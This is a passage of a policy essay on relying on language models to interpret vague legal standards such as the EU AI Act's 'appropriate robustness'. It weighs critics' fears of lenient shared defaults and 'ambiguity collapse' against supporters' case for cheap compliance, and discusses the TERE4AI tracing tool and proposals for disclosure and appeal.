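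An audit would catch fewer mistakes if the auditor used the same model as the firm. In AIReg-Bench, the most lenient model, o3 mini, passed at least 31 (42 per cent) of the roughly 73 files that the median annotator failed. If a firm used o3 mini and its auditor was just as lenient but made mistakes independently, about 18 per cent of such files would pass both checks (0.42 × 0.42). If the auditor also used o3 mini, with a similar prompt, nearly all of the 42 per cent would pass both.

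### When courts accept what organisations already do

The best evidence for the last step comes from American employment law. Employers responded to the ban on discrimination by creating grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe in *When organizations rule* how these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and then for judges. They call this legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

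*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* examines a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the presence of structures such as grievance procedures without scrutinising them. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, since a firm with a good grievance procedure may also discriminate less, but a judge cannot know whether a procedure is good without examining it. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), Edelman's later book concludes that many of these practices appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it.

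*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) applies the theory to AI companies. It draws on Waldman's research on privacy law, where vague statutes and rules about process let companies' lawyers and consultants be the first to decide what compliance means. Regulators without specific requirements to enforce then increasingly accept the companies' internal structures as evidence of compliance, and may eventually treat them as compliance itself. Regulators can still refuse to do this, as Spain's data protection authority did when it fined FC Barcelona and rejected a privacy assessment that had the right headings but lacked the substance.

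A model's assessment of a file could easily become a structure of this kind, because it has a score, reasons and citations, and looks like the product of a careful process. But Edelman's evidence concerns personnel policies over several decades. That judges will defer to a model's assessment as they deferred to a grievance procedure is a prediction.

Cofone makes a related prediction about AI providers in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published in Just Security. Most of the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act are late, so a provider that certifies its system without them has to decide what the requirements mean. Cofone expects courts in the first cases to refer back to what providers wrote, because little else will be available, which would mean judging providers by a standard they set themselves.

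Cofone's main example is a public agency that uses AI to detect fraud when no standard limits the rate of false alarms. The agency or its supplier writes down what rate it considers acceptable. When people complain that the system wrongly accused them, a court will look closely at that document. In a similar case, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. Cofone argues that a published limit on errors could have forced an earlier correction. The Dutch case supports his claim that missing standards can do great harm, but not his claim that courts will adopt the standards providers write.

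He finds the same gap in American hiring law. Federal guidelines from 1978 tell employers how to compare the pass rates of different groups, what difference counts as a problem, and how to show that a test predicts performance at work. The guidelines were written with paper-and-pencil tests in mind, so employers that use AI to sort applications have to work out for themselves how to apply them.

Cofone writes about companies interpreting the law themselves. If a company asks a language model instead, the model's developer also influences the standard, probably without knowing the company exists. Some developers may soon write standards more openly. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan their own body, modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would cover the most advanced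 models, so it would probably not decide how robust hiring software has to be.

### What critics fear from a shared default

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model gives only one reading of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the argument people would otherwise have about it. They accept that people and institutions settle vague terms all the time, and that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. They worry more about models because a model has the same tendency across a huge number of questions, and users often take its answer as final and usually have no procedure for challenging it.

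One concern Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise is "normative smuggling", in which the model's values replace the user's without either party mentioning it. Suppose a manager asks which applicant is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or how well someone works in a team. The model may settle on whatever is easiest to find in a CV and name a candidate, and the manager may believe that the choice was objective.

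They also warn of lock-in, because an early reading becomes hard to change once people have built their routines around it. Courts can reduce this risk by deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to decide a dispute that has come too early, but a model that has to fill in a yes/no box can't do either. Its answers may also become training data for later models. Social scientists already use models to label posts as "toxic", and other researchers may then treat those labels as correct. One dataset on Hugging Face contains 80,000 examples of AI agents carrying out EU compliance tasks. If a model wrote such examples, its readings could pass to every agent trained on them.

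Vagueness can also be useful. A model that gives a general word one meaning for everybody can undo the compromise that let legislators pass the law. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also mention Shiffrin's argument that some uncertainty makes people more careful. Towns that removed road markings and signals from shared streets have sometimes seen slower traffic and fewer accidents, because drivers had to watch one another. Similarly, a company unsure whether 86 per cent accuracy on misspelt applications is enough has a reason to keep improving its software, but less reason once a model has given the file a 4 out of 5.

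Measuring agreement between models cannot test the theory, because both agreement and disagreement can count as evidence for it. When He and colleagues found that models disagreed about written principles, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took this as a sign of several defensible moral positions. They added that agreement might have been more troubling, since it would have hidden those positions. Their point about He's experiment is reasonable, but a better test of the theory would be whether people who rely on a model remain aware of other readings, and whether anyone with authority can still overturn the model's reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and call for empirical work of this kind.

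### What supporters expect from cheap compliance

Supporters first argue that models will make it cheaper to follow the law. Ohm predicts that AI will reduce the cost of compliance work almost to zero, and that inexpensive consultancies will pass the savings on to small firms. Many duties in the AI Act involve collecting information, summarising it and writing it up, which models do well. The company with the job-application software could get a first draft of its technical documentation without paying a large law firm. If Ohm is right, opponents of new regulation will also lose one of their main arguments, that compliance is too expensive.

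A model could also treat firms more evenly than lawyers do. Firms that used the same model in the same way would get similar results for similar files, whereas the annotators in AIReg-Bench differed widely in strictness. Even treatment benefits competing firms, but it does not help rejected applicants if the model's reading is too lenient.

In cybersecurity, companies often have to satisfy several regulators at once. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Pearl and Healey (2026) argue that AI can greatly reduce the cost of overlapping rules. They still want regulators to write better rules, but think it has never mattered less whether the rules match. They expect AI to help especially with duplicative or burdensome rules. That seems plausible, because a model that fills in two forms about the same incident mostly has to rearrange the same facts. But if two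 rules conflict, or both require "reasonable" security, somebody still has to choose a reading.

Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, also suggests replacing compliance checklists with automation and continuous testing. This would avoid a weakness of AIReg-Bench, where models judged a description of a system rather than the system itself. A firm could test daily how its software handles misspelt applications, but it would still need to know what result is good enough.

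O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, would go further and give compliance tools a role in the law. One of their proposals, summarised in Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, is that regulators might treat the proper use of such a tool as rebuttable evidence that a firm has complied, or might inspect the firm less often. This resembles the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, except that the firm earns it by using a tool. The proposal could save everyone time when applied to a rule, such as the duty to declare a system's accuracy, but with a vague standard it would give the tool's default reading legal weight before courts had got used to that reading.

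A second proposal is to delay a regulation until AI can automate compliance with it. In one example, a law on exporting certain AI models would take effect once a tool could determine which models the law covered, with an error rate of at most 1 per cent in either direction and a cost of at most $10,000 per check. If the law required "appropriate robustness", testers could measure that error rate only against the majority view of a panel of experts, which would then become the standard the tool had to learn.

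### Paperwork and judgment

The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Ohm uses "compliance costs" to mean paperwork, and excludes the changes a law requires in a product or a company's behaviour. But the paperwork includes steps that until now have needed human interpretation and judgment. Critics object to handing those steps to a model, and have much less reason to object when a model formats a report or finds the right article.

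Each side also concedes several points. Ohm accepts that some provisions of the AI Act are vague or contradictory, that a model cannot fix this alone, and that ambiguous regulations will be hard to automate. He also warns that cheap compliance could tempt governments to write laws too complex for people to understand. Lawfare lists other duties that may stay expensive, such as having people try to make a system fail, or waiting several months before releasing a model. Cofone accepts that providers take a risk when they write their own standards, because a court may reject those standards. He also expects the gap in standards to narrow eventually, though perhaps only after major failures.

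The evidence favours the supporters on finding and arranging information, which the best AI Act assistants did well, and the critics on thresholds. Ohm's concession also understates the danger. If automation visibly failed on vague provisions, a firm would notice and call a lawyer. But a model answers a question about "appropriate" robustness as fluently as one about a deadline, so the firm may not notice that only the answer about the deadline came from the Act.

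### Tracing requirements to the Act

Linking every requirement to the legal text it comes from can make the difference visible. TERE4AI, an open-source tool, does this for the EU AI Act. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A script first divides the Act into articles, paragraphs and points. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then extracts the individual duties, permissions and exemptions from 30 of the articles and annexes, and a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepts or rejects each one.

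When a developer submits a system's documentation, GPT-6 Astra proposes facts about the system. The tool keeps a fact only if it can find the supporting quotation. The developer can correct the facts before fixed rules determine the system's risk class. GPT-6 Astra then writes requirements for that system, each with a citation to the relevant duties.

The researchers tried the tool on a program that ranks CVs and another that analyses medical images, and it produced 250 requirements. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37 for correctness, completeness and clarity, and judged whether each was specific to the system. Claude rated the same 37. The table shows how many received a high rating (4 or 5 out of 5, or "yes" for specificity) from most of the experts, and how often Claude agreed with that majority.

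| Criterion | Rated high by most experts | Claude agreed with the majority | Agreement if Claude had rated everything high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Complete | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Clear | 35 of 37 | 31 of 37 | 35 of 37 |
| Specific to the system | 36 of 37 | 30 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The experts found few faults, which is encouraging, but Claude did no better than a judge that approved everything. The experts were not lawyers, and they checked each requirement against the wording it cited, but not whether the tool had cited the right provisions or missed others. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues do not claim legal compliance and want people to review the output.

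Some experts noted that requirements with subjective wording leave open how much a developer must do and how anyone would verify it. A developer who follows a link to Article 15 can see that the word "appropriate" comes from the Act and that any figure in the requirement does not. Such a link would have helped the Hugging Face owner who attributed the compute threshold to the Act, though it would not have shown what figure to use instead.

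Tracing also leaves some disagreements about classification unresolved. The tool classed the medical-imaging program as high-risk because it treated the program as sorting people by biometric data. Three of the experts agreed that it was high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. Two experts, including one who agreed with the classification, said the documentation alone did not support the biometric rule the tool had applied.

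### Flagging a vague term and showing rival readings

A tool could also warn the user when the law can be read in more than one way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that chatbots display several interpretations side by side, with a short reason for each, and let users ask for a stricter or more permissive reading. For the job-application software, the chatbot might show the compliance officer one reading that compares the drop in accuracy with that of competing products, and another that compares it with how well human recruiters handle spelling mistakes. Under a third, compliance might depend on whether the drop falls mainly on one group of applicants.

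The model first has to detect that a term or requirement is doubtful, and the TERE4AI study offers a little evidence on this. Claude flagged seven requirements as not specific to the system, including all six that at least one expert had doubted. Those rested on provisions that are optional or apply only under certain conditions. But the instructions included an example of this kind, which may have guided both Claude and the experts. On clarity, Claude missed both requirements that most experts found unclear and marked down four that no expert found unclear. The two unclear requirements were also the longest in the sample, so the study did not directly test whether Claude can identify open texture.

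Another approach treats a model's inconsistency as a warning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the policy's writers, who may then clarify the policy. A compliance department could do the same with Article 15.

Rewording a question to see whether a model's answer changes catches cases close to that model's own threshold, which may not be the cases lawyers disagree about. Suppose one model treats about 85 per cent accuracy as the minimum and another treats 70 per cent as enough. The first may give inconsistent answers about a system that scores 86 per cent, but the second will probably pass it under every paraphrase. Asking several models would therefore be a better way to detect disputed cases than giving one lenient model several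 paraphrases.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that a model could compare a new case with decided examples instead of applying an abstract definition. In the experiment on Chinese court rulings, examples improved the model's accuracy more than any general list of considerations did. For Article 15, someone with authority would first have to supply the examples.

### Official readings, disclosure and appeal

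A regulator could publish such examples in a form that compliance tools can retrieve. Each could describe a system, its test results and whether the regulator considered them acceptable. A tool like TERE4AI could attach each example to the provision it explains, since it already records where each duty comes from. Firms would then have a reading from a body with some authority instead of a model's default. But the compute threshold on Hugging Face shows how easily people drop the caveats from an official number, so tools would have to display the legal status and date of each reading next to it.

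Publishing a reading helps only if it is specific enough. A useful criterion from Just Security is whether a regulator can use a rule to evaluate a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. Guidance that tells a company to "document an appropriate robustness test" doesn't meet this criterion, because the company chooses both the test and the passing score. It would if it named the test and the comparison. Cofone recommends that lawyers and engineers draft provisions together, and that research funders support concepts both groups can use. He concedes that neither step would close the gap alone, partly because standards bodies lack money and industry members may prefer loose wording.

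Disclosure would make it harder to hide a convenient reading. A compliance file could record the model used, the full prompt, the number of runs and every verdict, including any the firm disliked. An auditor would then see that the borderline file had passed once in five attempts, and could put the same question to another model. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues published their prompts and named the exact models, so this is practical at least for researchers. Companies may object that prompts reveal trade secrets, but they could show them only to the regulator. Edelman's research suggests a risk that regulators will come to treat the record's existence as proof of care without reading it.

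The people affected also need a way to challenge the result. A rejected applicant takes no part in the employer's or the software company's compliance assessment, and usually cannot know that the company set its own standard. If regulators accepted the use of a compliance tool as rebuttable evidence, the applicant could rebut it only with access to the file and a procedure for contesting it. The reviewer hearing the appeal would need the authority to reject the model's reading, which the head of the humanities agency lacked when he objected to ChatGPT's explanations. The reviewer should also examine the facts independently, because the same model would often repeat its first answer if asked again.
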